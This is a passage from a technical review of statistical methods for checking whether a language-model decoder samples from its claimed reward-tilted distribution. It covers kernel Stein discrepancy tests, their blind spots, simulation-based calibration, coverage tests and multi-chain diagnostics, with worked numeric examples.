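Baum and colleagues gave each test 30 sequences from the faulty walk. KSD had more power than an MMD test with 100 samples from the target, and more than a likelihood-ratio test that allowed for any process in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The problem favoured a test that uses the target's probabilities, because a correct walk never stays put, so staying put even once rules out the target. They also used a parametric bootstrap, which was easy here but would take a lot of computation for a strongly tilted target.

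Given eight samples from a faulty process whose next symbol depends on the previous two, KSD rejected more often as the sequences grew longer, and it did better than MMD with 100 target samples. KSD is much less sensitive to errors in the distribution of lengths.

The synthetic experiment closest to a reward-tilted target used sequences of up to 20 symbols from an alphabet of three. Each sequence had weight exp(C · length + θ · repeats), where "repeats" counts the times a symbol follows itself. This is equivalent to a uniform base model with a reward for length and repetition. The target had θ = 1, and the faulty samples were drawn with θ between 0.75 and 1.25, with C adjusted to keep the lengths unchanged. KSD had more power than MMD across this range. KSD needed only the unnormalised weights, although Baum and colleagues could also calculate Z in this small problem.

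### A test on GPT-2

Baum and colleagues also tested a real language model, GPT-2. They gave it the prompt "How are", let it add up to five tokens, and discarded any continuation that did not reach a question mark. The target is therefore the base model conditioned on writing a short question, and Z is the probability that the base model writes one. For the faulty sampler, they mixed in questions that GPT-2 wrote after the prompt "Where is".

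Each test used 50 responses. KSD edited only one position, using 16 tokens that were likely in context, and set its threshold with the wild bootstrap. It detected the mixture more often than MMD did. When only a small proportion of the responses came from the other prompt, the version with insertions and deletions had more power than the one with replacements alone.

This is direct evidence that a Stein test can work on language-model output without Z or exact samples. But the continuations were at most five tokens long, and there was no reward model. Baum and colleagues also chose prompts that usually led to questions, so rejection sampling took little compute and supplied the samples for MMD. An auditor of such a decoder could therefore have used either MMD or the Stein test.

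Biologists face a similar problem with models of proteins and DNA, whose sequences also vary in length. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Biological Sequences* (2023) introduces KSD-B, a KSD that can incorporate biological measures of sequence similarity. Another paper on the method, *Kernelized Stein Discrepancies for Biological Sequences*, also presents KSD-B as the first KSD for arbitrary distributions over variable-length sequences, so Baum and colleagues' claim to be first is open to dispute.

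KSD-B is guaranteed to approach zero as a sampler's budget grows if and only if the sampler approaches the target. This would suit a test of a provider's claim that a decoder converges as it uses more candidates or steps. A single KSD value does not show how close the decoder is to the target, because its scale depends on the kernel and the neighbourhood.

### Many prompts with few responses each

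Each of these tests uses responses to a single prompt, but a provider's claim usually covers many prompts. Collecting 50 responses to each of 1,000 prompts takes 50,000 requests. *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Matteucci and Kalinke, 2026) develops a test that needs only one response per prompt.

Let u_i be a prompt and x_i its response. Applied to text, their statistic is

D² = (1/n²) · Σ_{i,j} k_P(u_i, u_j) · h(x_i, x_j)

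Here k_P measures similarity between prompts, and h calculates the rates for each response using the target for its own prompt. Each prompt has its own Z, but every Z cancels. Matteucci and Kalinke prove that, with suitable kernels, the true discrepancy is zero only if the responses follow the target for almost every prompt. They set the threshold with a wild bootstrap that uses random signs.

The prompt kernel determines which responses the test combines. Suppose the average of (A f)(x) for "starts with b" is 0.190 on half of the prompts and −0.190 on the other half. If the kernel gives every pair of prompts a similarity of 1, the errors cancel. If it gives prompts in the same half a similarity of 1 and prompts in different halves a similarity of 0, the errors don't cancel, and D² for this test function is 0.190²/2 = 0.018. If it gives every pair of different prompts a similarity of 0, responses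 to different prompts can't reinforce each other. The test is therefore most useful when similar prompts lead to similar errors and the kernel gives those prompts a high similarity.

Matteucci and Kalinke tried the method on pairs of angles that describe a protein's shape and on rankings of six items, using a number between −1 and 1 in place of the prompt. The false-positive rate stayed near 5%. The test had about the same power as MMD when the whole distribution was wrong, and more power when the error affected only a fifth of cases. MMD barely detected this smaller error in the rankings, but it was at a disadvantage because it had to split the data in half.

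None of these experiments used text. The rankings covered six items, so only 720 were possible. The operator for discrete data compared each ranking with the next one in a fixed cycle instead of trying several edits. The framework can in principle use the edits of Baum and colleagues, but Matteucci and Kalinke did not test this.

An older conditional test works on sequences, but it is a form of MMD and needs samples from the target. In *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models*, Glaser, Paul and colleagues (2024) compare one observed sequence with one target sample for each input, then combine the comparisons using a kernel on the inputs. If the two come from the same distribution, swapping them only changes the sign of their contribution. A bootstrap with random signs therefore controls the false-positive rate at any sample size, which the wild bootstrap for KSD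 does not guarantee.

They tested it on ProteinMPNN, a model that proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein structure. Using between 100 and 1,000 structures, they tried to distinguish the target, the model at temperature 0.1, from the same model at 0.11, 0.15 and 0.20. The measured discrepancy increased with the difference in temperature, and the test detected differences large enough to matter to the model's users. A provider could introduce the same kind of discrepancy by serving a decoder at the wrong temperature.

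Drawing one target sample per input is easy with ProteinMPNN, but a reward-tilted language model requires rejection sampling. A conditional KSD would avoid this sampling, but the auditor would have to calculate the base probability and reward of every edited text.

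## What do Stein tests miss in text?

A Stein test compares each response with slightly edited versions of itself. It is good at finding errors that a small edit can expose, such as a preference for the wrong word, but much worse at finding errors in the relative frequencies of responses that are many edits apart.

### Wrong proportions between kinds of response

Suppose the target refuses a request half the time and answers it half the time. One-token edits can turn the refusal into the answer only by passing through a garbled mixture of the two, which has probability 0.000001 under the target. The decoder refuses with probability 0.8, answers with probability 0.2, and returns the garbled text as rarely as the target does. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.3.

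| From | To | Rate | Decoder's probability | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Garbled text | 0.000002 | 0.8 | 0.0000016 |
| Garbled text | Refusal | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.0000010 |
| Garbled text | Answer | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.0000010 |
| Answer | Garbled text | 0.000002 | 0.2 | 0.0000004 |

The net flow from refusals to answers is 0.0000006. It would be 0.3 if a single edit could exchange the refusal and the answer.

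An auditor who knew that the target refuses half the time would notice the error within 50 responses, about 40 of which would be refusals. But the Stein test doesn't use the target's refusal rate, which depends on the total weight of all refusals and all answers. Real refusals and answers also come in many wordings, and chance variation among them would hide the signal. With n responses, the estimate of KSD² varies by roughly 1/n, while the squared signal is below 10^−12, so the test would require on the order of a trillion responses.

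In the three-text example, a small sample can also cause a false alarm. Let the test function be 1 for the garbled text and 0 otherwise. Then (A f)(x) is 0.000002 for the refusal and the answer, and −2 for the garbled text. These values average to zero under the target, but a sample of 1,000 responses has only a 0.1% chance of including the garbled text. Without it, every response gives the same small positive value, and the wild bootstrap rejects even a correct decoder. Variation in wording would usually hide this effect too.

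Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, describe the same problem for continuous data. Their target is a mixture of two bell curves. When the curves are far apart, the gradient of the log density at almost any point depends almost entirely on the nearer curve and hardly at all on the curves' weights. They measured the difference in gradients with the Fisher divergence, which puts an upper limit on the Stein discrepancy. The divergence was 0.000000038 between a mixture with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and one with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.000000055 for samples that missed one of two equally likely curves.

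*Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) shows that discrete data have the same problem. For a mixture of two Poisson distributions, a discrete version of the Fisher divergence identified the right proportions when the distributions overlapped, but was almost constant when they were far apart.

For continuous data, the Stein discrepancy is the fastest rate at which small movements of the sample can reduce its KL divergence from the target (Liu, Mackey and Oates). In the refusal example, KL(q‖π) is 0.193, but small movements hardly reduce it because a refusal must cross the gap to become an answer.

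Late guidance and Metropolis-Hastings samplers that revise only the end of a response make this kind of error. Editing the first token exposed the error in the two-token example. But in a long refusal, changing "I can't" to "Sure" leaves the rest of the refusal in place, and the resulting text is so unlikely that the edit has almost no effect on the test.

### Can an auditor bridge the gap?

For continuous data, one approach is to add noise until separate clusters overlap. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) reports that models trained on noisy data can get the clusters' proportions right. Wenliang and Kanagawa tried adding noise to the sample and raising the temperature of the target to match. This made the KSD more sensitive, but it still could not reliably identify the correct proportions. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for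 Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) reports that comparing higher derivatives of the log density doesn't solve the problem either.

Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) point out in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* that adding noise to the target makes its gradient intractable. They instead move the sampled points between clusters with Metropolis-Hastings steps, then run the Stein test. These steps leave the target unchanged, so a correct sampler still passes at the usual rate.

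For example, suppose a decoder can return two refusals, R1 and R2, and two answers, A1 and A2, each with target probability 0.25. It actually returns each refusal with probability 0.4 and each answer with probability 0.1. Edits between the two refusals, or between the two answers, do not detect this mismatch. The auditor then goes through the sample and, with probability one half, changes each R1 to A1 and each A1 to R1. R1 and A1 now each have probability 0.25, while R2 stays at 0.4 and A2 at 0.1. Because the two refusals no longer have equal probability, an edit between them gives a net flow of 0.075.

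If the auditor also exchanged R2 and A2, all four texts would have probability 0.25 and the error would disappear. Liu, Duncan and Gandy found a similar problem when their jumps lined up the clusters exactly, so they tried 51 jump sizes.

With 1,000 samples from two bell curves whose centres were six standard deviations apart, the ordinary KSD test rejected about 5% of the time, whatever proportion of the samples came from each curve. The perturbed tests rejected almost every time once the proportions were clearly wrong. In a harder problem, inferring the positions of sensors from noisy distances, one sampler setting clearly missed some of the likely positions. The perturbed test with tuned jumps rejected 8 of 10 runs at that setting, while the ordinary test and the untuned perturbed test rejected none.

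The method requires the auditor to find the target's peaks and its curvature at each one, which Liu, Duncan and Gandy say can be extremely challenging in high dimensions. Text has no curvature, but an auditor can add an exchange such as R1 for A1 to the neighbourhood. In the example, this gives a net flow of 0.15 without perturbation. It helps only if the decoder returns the chosen texts often enough, which may happen with a stock refusal but almost certainly won't with a particular 300-word answer.

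Counting refusals directly may be easier. The auditor can estimate the target's refusal rate by weighting base-model responses by exp(r/beta), though this can miss rare, high-reward responses, just as estimating Z can.

### Errors in length

Baum and colleagues found that their KSD test was also insensitive to length. They generated sequences from a random process with ten symbols. The faulty sampler chose each symbol correctly but stopped too late, so its sequences averaged between 8 and 20 symbols instead of 8. KSD failed to reject across this range, while MMD and the likelihood-ratio tests did better. In a separate comparison using 30 sequences with an average length of 20, MMD rejected 69% of the time and KSD only 3.5%, even when KSD allowed edits anywhere in the sequence. Restricting the edits to insertions and deletions did not help.

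A calculation based on length alone suggests why. Under the target, each length is 0.875 times as likely as the length one symbol shorter. For the faulty sampler, whose average length is 20, the factor is 0.95. An insertion or deletion changes the length by one, so it tests only the small difference between these factors. Over many symbols, that difference compounds to a total variation distance of 0.34.

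If the test function is the length itself, the average of (A f)(x) for 30 faulty sequences is about 1.2 standard errors from zero, while their average length is almost nine standard errors from its correct value. Baum and colleagues therefore recommend testing the length distribution directly if it matters. This is worth doing for a power distribution, which can strongly favour short responses, but the auditor first needs to know the target's length distribution.

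### Edits with zero probability

Top-p truncation and hard constraints give some texts a target probability of zero. If an edit would produce such a text, the edit's rate is zero and the formula still works. If the decoder returns such a text, the auditor can reject the claim without a Stein test, after checking that the provider's software and the auditor's keep the same tokens when truncating.

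Forbidden texts can cut the neighbourhood into separate pieces. The test then can't detect when the decoder samples the pieces in the wrong proportions, as with last-token edits in the two-token example.

The neighbourhood may have been disconnected in Baum and colleagues' test on GPT-2, which allowed only the 16 most likely tokens at each step. For example, getting from "Where is my pigeon?" to "Where is the cat?" by their edits means passing through "Where is my?" and "Where is the?", which the truncation probably excludes. The version of their test that used only replacements definitely had a disconnected neighbourhood, because it could not change the length. Both versions still detected the mixture of prompts in that experiment, so a test with a disconnected neighbourhood can still find errors, but it is no longer guaranteed to find every error eventually.

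Larger edits can sometimes reconnect the pieces. For example, if the output must have balanced brackets, the auditor can't delete a single bracket but can insert or delete a matching pair.

### The cost of scoring edits

A 500-token response with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 50 million possible one-token substitutions. Each requires a base-model probability and, for a reward-tilted target, a reward score. The table compares this with trying only 16 likely substitutes.

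| Substitutions tried | Per response | For 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary, all 500 positions | 50 million | 2.5 billion |
| 16 tokens, all 500 positions | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| 16 tokens, one position | 16 | 800 |

At 1,000 substitutions per second, the first option would take 29 days and the second less than seven minutes. The auditor has to run the base model again for each substitution, because each one changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. A single run gives the probability of every possible token at every position, but only given the original tokens before it.

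If an auditor limits substitutes to the 16 most likely tokens, the neighbourhood must still be symmetric, meaning that every allowed substitution can be reversed. This held in Baum and colleagues' test on GPT-2 because the target allowed only the top 16 tokens. With an untruncated target, the decoder might return the 40th most likely token, which the auditor could replace with a top-16 token but couldn't then restore. To keep the test valid, the auditor would have to leave that token unchanged, and the test could then miss errors in how often the decoder uses rare tokens.

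Random substitutions avoid this problem and can give an unbiased estimate of the full sum. But nearly all of them would produce nonsense, so the auditor would need a very large number to include the few that matter.

### Unnatural text and ambiguous tokens

Even a plausible substitute can make the rest of a response ungrammatical, and a reward model trained on ordinary responses may score such text arbitrarily. Suppose an edit makes a response a million times less likely under the base model, but the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point higher. With beta = 0.05, the tilt multiplies the weight by about 485 million, so the edited text has about 485 times the target weight of the original.

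The test is still valid, because the target includes the reward model's mistakes, and a decoder that never returns the nonsense text does miss the announced target. But a rejection for that reason is little evidence that users would be better off with a more accurate sampler. An auditor should therefore check which edits contributed most to a rejection.

A different problem is that tokenisation can make the test reject a correct decoder. Suppose a string has two tokenisations, with probabilities 0.04 and 0.01, and an edited string has only one, with probability 0.04. If the provider's target is a distribution over strings, the two strings have weights of 0.05 and 0.04. An auditor who counts only the usual tokenisation would give both a weight of 0.04 and calculate a rate of 0.5 in each direction. If these were the only two strings, a correct decoder would have a net flow of 0.056 instead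 of zero, and with enough responses the test would reject it.

The auditor can avoid this by testing token sequences instead of strings, if the provider supplies the tokens and states its target in terms of tokens. Otherwise, the auditor has to sum the probabilities of every tokenisation of every edited text, which takes more computation.

### Do better kernels or estimators help?

A linear kernel makes the test's threshold easier to calculate but can miss errors that richer kernels detect, as *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* (2025) points out.

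In Baum and colleagues' experiments, the kernel that worked best on average counts shared runs of symbols, but it failed badly on one problem. The target was a series of independent, biased coin flips, and the faulty sampler alternated between 0 and 1. With replacements allowed anywhere, the test using this kernel rejected the sampler only 0.5% of the time. With the same edits, a kernel that compares sequences position by position rejected it about 80% of the time.

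A universal kernel, which can approximate essentially any test function, avoids such complete failures. Amin, Weinstein and Marks study this property for DNA and proteins in *Biological Sequence Kernels with Guaranteed Flexibility* (2023), and Glaser and colleagues note that many sequence kernels have it. But an auditor can't infer from universality how many responses the test will need.

Cribeiro-Ramallo, Aich and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Minimax Lower Bound of Kernel Stein Discrepancy Estimation* that no method can estimate KSD from n responses with a worst-case error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Existing estimators already achieve this rate, so halving that error will always take about four times as many responses. For continuous data and a Gaussian kernel, their bound also suggests that estimation may become exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows.

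Testing whether KSD is zero is a different task from estimating its value, and the standard method for testing can be improved. Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Goodness-of-Fit Testing with Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, break the relative error q(y)/π(y) − 1 into patterns. KSD² is the sum of the patterns' squared sizes, each multiplied by a weight, and these weights fall towards zero. In the refusal example with the one-hot kernel, the pattern "too many refusals, too few answers" has a weight of about 2 × 10^−12.

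The regularised test makes the weights more equal. In one case covered by the theory, the weights fall as 1/i² and the errors are moderately smooth. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary KSD test then needs about 10,000 samples to detect a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, while a test with the best possible rate would need about 300. The regularised test was also more powerful than the ordinary one in experiments on ordinary continuous data, points on a sphere and random functions, but the experiments did not include text.

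Those constant factors could be enormous for an error as hard to detect as a wrong refusal rate. The rates also assume a smooth error, meaning one that lies mostly in patterns with larger weights.

Without such an assumption, a Stein test still faces the sample-size barrier, which applies even to an auditor who knows every target probability exactly. In the earlier example of a decoder that returns only a random half of many equally likely responses, every target ratio is 1, so the ratios don't help the auditor avoid the barrier.

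## Can simulation-based calibration be applied to a decoder?

Stein tests are weak at detecting when a decoder produces very different kinds of response in the wrong proportions. Exact samples from the target would reveal such errors, but they take a lot of computation when the tilt is strong. To get exact samples with simulation-based calibration (SBC), the auditor draws an answer first and then generates a problem for which that answer is a random draw from the target.

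### How the method works

SBC comes from Bayesian statistics. A prior distribution describes how plausible each value of an unknown parameter is before any data arrive, and the posterior distribution describes this afterwards. The parameter might be the share of a population with a disease, and the data might be the results of a survey. The posterior usually has an intractable normalising constant, so statisticians sample from it with algorithms such as Metropolis-Hastings. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, check such a sampler as follows:

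1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Give the sampler only the data, and collect M draws from what should be the posterior.
4. Count how many of the M draws are below the true value. This count, from 0 to M, is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat with new parameter values, and test whether all M + 1 ranks are equally common.

The method works because drawing the parameter from the prior and then simulating the data gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then the parameter from its posterior. The true value is therefore an exact posterior draw for its dataset. If the sampler is correct, the true value and the sampler's M draws are M + 1 independent draws from that posterior, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them.

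A single run is weak evidence of whether a program is correct. Talts and colleagues describe a case in which the simulated data happen to be extreme, so a correct program seems to miss the true value, while a program with variances that are far too large seems to find it. Over many runs, the pattern of ranks can suggest what is wrong. Ranks bunch in the middle if the sampler's distribution is too wide, and at both ends if it is too narrow. If the draws are too high or too low, ranks near one end are more common than ranks near the other. With 10,000 simulated datasets and 100 draws for each, the method showed that a popular automatic approximation badly misestimated the slope in a simple linear regression.

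Ties need special treatment, especially for text, where many responses may have the same length or reward. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) choose the rank at random from the tied positions, which keeps the ranks uniform for a correct sampler. For example, if three draws are below the true value and two are equal to it, the rank is 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability.

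Correlated draws also distort the ranks. Successive states of a Markov chain resemble each other, so they tend to fall on the same side of the true value, which makes very low and very high ranks too common. Talts and colleagues thin the chain, keeping only as many evenly spaced states as its effective sample size. This is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

An auditor can avoid thinning by making a separate request for each draw. This is also the right way to test a Metropolis-Hastings decoder that stops early, because the later states of one long chain may be accurate even if the response the decoder delivers after ten steps is not.

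### Free exact samples from infilling

Infilling means writing a missing passage that fits the text after it. To test a decoder on this task, the auditor generates a complete text with the base model, hides a passage, and gives the decoder the rest. The hidden passage serves as the parameter and the text after it as the data. Zhao and colleagues point out that text generated in this way supplies an exact sample from the posterior.

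The auditor can get the exact sample with one run of the base model, however improbable the ending is, because the auditor accepts whatever ending the base model produces. Rejection sampling for one particular ending could take a million runs. Some bounds on a decoder's distance from its target also require an exact sample, which the auditor can get the same way.

An auditor can run a reward-guided decoder on this task if its code accepts any reward function. Let x be the missing passage and e the ending, and set the reward to

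r(x) = beta · log p(e | x)

Then exp(r(x)/beta) equals p(e | x), and the reward-tilted target is the base model's distribution of the missing passage given the ending. The calibration test therefore runs the advertised code with a different reward. A decoder could pass and still fail to sample from its target under the advertised reward model, for instance because that reward tilts the base distribution much more strongly.

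In the two-token example, suppose the auditor hides the first token and shows the second. Soft best-of-2 draws two candidates for the first token and picks one in proportion to how probable each makes the second token.

| Ending shown | Share of runs | Exact probability that the first token is a | Soft best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.643 | 0.571 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The decoder is wrong for both endings, but over all runs it starts with "a" exactly half the time, as it should. With one decoder response per run, an SBC test on the first token would find no error.

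### An "accepted" event for reward-tilted targets

The second way to adapt SBC is to keep the advertised reward and treat the acceptance step of rejection sampling as the data. The auditor draws a response from the base model and marks it "accepted" with probability exp((r − r_max)/beta), so each accepted response is an exact sample from the target distribution.

For one fixed prompt, the auditor just ranks rejection samples among the decoder's responses. As Zhao and colleagues note, this requires the same maximum reward as rejection sampling, and SBC does not raise the acceptance rate.

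The advantage comes from using many prompts, because the auditor can combine ranks from different prompts whatever their Z, as in the rank test for model services. For example, an auditor could take one accepted response and 19 decoder responses for each of 500 prompts. This takes 9,500 decoder requests, and each of the 20 possible ranks should come up about 25 times. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 runs for each bar of the histogram.

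### A decoder that ignores the reward

Modrák and colleagues show that SBC can detect a sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior, which many statisticians had long believed impossible. Whether it does depends on the test quantity, the number used to rank the draws. Averaged over all simulated datasets, the true values and this sampler's draws both follow the prior, so any test quantity that depends only on the parameter has uniform ranks, as it would with a correct sampler.

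A decoder fails in the equivalent way if it ignores the reward and returns base-model responses. Suppose the auditor in the two-token example keeps every simulated response, whether accepted or rejected, and the decoder returns base-model responses in both cases.

| Case | Share of runs | Simulated response ends in b | Decoder's response ends in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.378 | 0.794 | 0.300 |
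| Not accepted | 0.622 | 0 | 0.300 |
| All runs | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The decoder is wrong in both cases, but the errors cancel exactly for every test quantity computed from the response alone, because the simulated responses, taken together, are also ordinary base-model responses.

Modrák and colleagues repair the test by ranking draws by a quantity that also depends on the data. They mainly recommend the likelihood, the probability of the observed data given the parameter. Here the data are the acceptance decision. In accepted cases the likelihood is 1 for texts ending in b and 1/9 for texts ending in a, while in rejected cases it is 0 for texts ending in b and 8/9 for texts ending in a. The order reverses between the two cases, so the errors now add up. With one decoder response per run, the simulated response ranks higher 69% of the time instead of 50%, and about 55 runs give an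 80% chance of rejecting the decoder.

In their experiment, Modrák and colleagues estimated two means from three observations. When the sampler drew from the prior, checking the likelihood detected the error after a handful of simulations, but checking the two means did not. When the sampler ignored only one of the three observations, detection took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. Checking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone detected the error much sooner.

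A provider normally offers no decoder for the "not accepted" case, so an auditor would keep only accepted responses and could detect this decoder by ranking them on reward. But the same weakness affects infilling. A decoder that reads only the first 20 tokens after the gap, and samples correctly given those, would pass on every test quantity that doesn't use the later tokens. To expose it, the auditor should rank passages by the probability of the later tokens given each passage.

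The same fix works for soft best-of-2, which makes partial use of the ending. If the auditor ranks first tokens by the probability they give to the ending, the exact sample ranks higher than the decoder's response 55% of the time. Detecting this small difference from 50% with 80% probability takes about 800 runs with one decoder response each.

### Which test quantities suit text?

The next table gives SBC results for the reward-tilted target of the two-token example, using only accepted responses. It shows how often an exact sample ranks above a single decoder response, with ties broken by a coin toss. A correct decoder gives 50%.

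| Test quantity | Guides only the last token | Exchanges ab and bb | Chooses tokens independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 54.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Base probability, p(y) | 50.0% | 73.0% | 56.8% |
| Target weight, w(y) | 59.4% | 74.5% | 54.9% |
| Target weight divided by decoder's probability, w(y)/q(y) | 61.8% | 81.9% | 60.1% |

Ranking texts by reward never reveals the errors in the second and third decoders, because both end their texts in b as often as they should. Ranking by base probability fails to reveal the first decoder's error only because this test uses one decoder response per run. That decoder returns both the most and the least probable texts too often, so with more responses per run the ranks of the exact samples would cluster in the middle.

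The last row has the highest figure for every decoder. Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the correct probability to the sampler's probability passes SBC only if the two distributions are equal. The auditor can leave Z out of this ratio, because dividing every weight for a prompt by the same constant doesn't change the ranks. Computing the ratio still requires q(y), which is available for some token-by-token decoders but generally not for best-of-N or sequential Monte Carlo.

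The target weight is a reasonable default when q(y) is unknown, because it combines the base probability and the reward. Using the reward alone would be risky. Modrák and colleagues found a similar limitation in the likelihood. In their example, a program that a software user had discussed online, a wrong exponent distorted the prior. Checking the prior density revealed the error quickly, but checking the likelihood took much longer.

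The decoder that chooses its tokens independently would also pass separate tests on its first and last tokens. Modrák and colleagues got the same result with a sampler that had the right distribution for each of two parameters but the wrong correlation between them. Both parameters passed, and the likelihood was the first quantity to show a serious problem. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which used 999 SBC runs to check a model of decision-making, also warns that uniform ranks for each parameter do not show that the joint distribution is correct.

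Length and refusal are also worth testing, because Stein tests can easily miss errors in both. The auditor doesn't need to know the target's length distribution or refusal rate, since the exact samples already reflect them. But each extra quantity tested adds a chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a correct decoder would fail at least one test about 40% of the time. Lowering the level for each test prevents this but makes real errors harder to detect, so the auditor should choose a few quantities before seeing any results.

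### Errors that cancel across prompts

Even a quantity that suits each prompt can miss errors that vary between prompts. Suppose a decoder's answers to coding questions are too long and its stories are too short. If the auditor ranks by length, low ranks are too common for code and high ranks are too common for stories, but the combined ranks could look uniform.

Modrák and colleagues built a sampler with this kind of fault. It passed simulation-based calibration on each parameter, but the ranks were clearly uneven when the researchers separated datasets with positive averages from those with negative averages. They also prove that if a quantity has the wrong distribution but its ranks are uniform overall, the ranks must be uneven on some subset of the datasets.

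Testing each type of prompt separately would find the error, but each test would have fewer runs and there would be more tests to correct for. Alternatively, the auditor can reverse the ranking for one type, using length for code and minus length for stories. The errors then add up, and a single test uses every run. This works only if the auditor suspects where the error changes direction. Modrák and colleagues had to construct their example of exact cancellation carefully, and they think it is unlikely to arise by accident except in samplers that ignore some of the data.

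A more ordinary problem is dilution, where failures on a few prompts are hard to detect among correct results on the rest. Suppose a decoder always returns responses with less reward than the exact sample on 2% of prompts, and is correct on the others. With one decoder response per prompt, the exact sample ranks higher 51% of the time instead of 50%, and an auditor would need about 20,000 prompts to detect this with 80% probability. The failure is easier to detect with more responses per prompt. With 99 responses for each of 500 prompts, the exact sample would rank first about 15 times, compared with about 5 times if the decoder were correct on every prompt.

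### Checking one case at a time

Ordinary SBC cannot check a sampler on one given dataset, because the auditor would need exact samples from the posterior for that dataset, as *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) points out. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement by checking whether the sampler is consistent with itself when it receives more data. They draw a parameter from the sampler's posterior for the real data, simulate new data from that parameter, and run the sampler again on the real and new data together. The rank of the original draw among the new draws should be uniformly distributed.

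They tested two equivalent ways of writing a model with 50 groups of five observations. Ordinary SBC found no problem with either after 500 runs. Posterior SBC, also with 500 runs, showed that each version was unreliable around a different dataset.

For infilling, the auditor would ask the decoder to fill a gap, let the base model extend the text past its end, and then ask the decoder to fill the same gap several times given the longer text. The first passage should rank uniformly among the later ones.

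A similar check for a reward-tilted target compares the decoder with itself at two values of beta. The auditor accepts each of the decoder's own responses with probability exp((r − r_max)/beta). This applies the tilt a second time, so the accepted responses should match the decoder's output when beta is halved. More responses are accepted than when sampling from the base model, because the decoder already produces high-reward responses more often. In the two-token example, the acceptance rate would be 82% for a correct decoder, compared with 38% for the base model.

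However, a decoder can be self-consistent without being correct. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased sampler would remain consistent as data accumulate, but a biased decoder easily could. A decoder that swaps ab and bb at both values of beta would pass, and so would one that samples perfectly but uses the wrong base model, such as a lower-precision copy. The check on beta can detect errors in how the decoder applies the reward, but it doesn't compare the decoder with the announced base model.

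### Coverage tests and trained classifiers

Coverage tests check whether regions contain the true value as often as they should, for example 90% of the time for a 90% region. A common version uses the smallest region that contains the required probability. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* shows that this version is a form of SBC in which the test quantity is the sampler's own probability density. This version therefore requires access to that density, and it cannot detect a sampler that returns the prior instead of the posterior.

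Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, propose a version called TARP, which needs only samples and a distance measure. For each dataset, they choose a reference point and calculate the proportion of the sampler's draws that are closer to it than the true value is. These proportions should be uniformly distributed across datasets, so TARP amounts to SBC with distance from the reference point as the test quantity.

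The choice of reference points can change the test's result. In an experiment with 500 simulated datasets, Lemos and colleagues found that a sampler that returned the prior passed when they chose the reference points without looking at the data, but failed when each point depended on the first observation in its dataset. For text, the reference could be another model's response to the same prompt, with edit distance as the distance measure. Lemos and colleagues prove that a sampler is accurate if it has correct coverage for every way of choosing reference points, but the proof assumes continuous distributions, so it does not apply directly to text.

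Coverage can also provide a graded score. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) compares several samplers by the average gap between their actual and intended coverage. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses simulations to correct a sampler's intervals. An auditor could correct an interval for response length in this way, but that would not correct the responses themselves.

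Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, remove the need to choose a test quantity by training a classifier to distinguish true values from the sampler's draws. Unlike a classifier that sees only responses, theirs also sees the data, or in this case the prompt. It can therefore learn that a decoder's code is too long and its stories are too short, and these errors don't cancel. The auditor would proceed as follows:

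1. For each prompt, collect one exact sample and M decoder responses.
2. Train the classifier on some of the prompts and measure its accuracy on the others.
3. Shuffle the labels within each held-out prompt many times, and reject if the real labels give much better predictions than the shuffled ones.

The false-positive rate is correct for any number of prompts. The classifier's score gives a lower bound on a measure of the distance between the two distributions. In experiments with normal distributions, the method always had more power than SBC corrected for multiple tests, and it sometimes matched SBC run with ten times as many simulations. A version that scores each draw separately can use every state of a Markov chain without thinning.

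Yao and Domke found that adding known log densities to the classifier's inputs greatly improved its predictions in a test on galaxy data. An auditor could also give the classifier the reward and base log-probability of each response. The galaxy test used 2,000 simulations with 500 draws each, or about a million examples. Drawing 2,000 exact samples would take 2,000 base-model texts for infilling and about 20 million for a reward-tilted target with an acceptance rate of one in 10,000. The reward-tilted test would also need a million responses from the decoder.

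## What do multiple chains and particles reveal?

Multi-chain diagnostics compare a sampler with itself, so unlike simulation-based calibration, they don't need exact samples. The auditor runs the same Markov chain several times from different starting points and checks whether the runs agree. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, the runs can't all have reached the target distribution.

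### R-hat

The usual statistic for this comparison is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed in 1992. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, set out its current form. The auditor records a test quantity, such as reward, at N states of each of M chains. W is the average variance within a chain, and B is N times the variance of the M chain averages. Then

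R-hat = √( [ (N − 1)/N · W + B/N ] / W )

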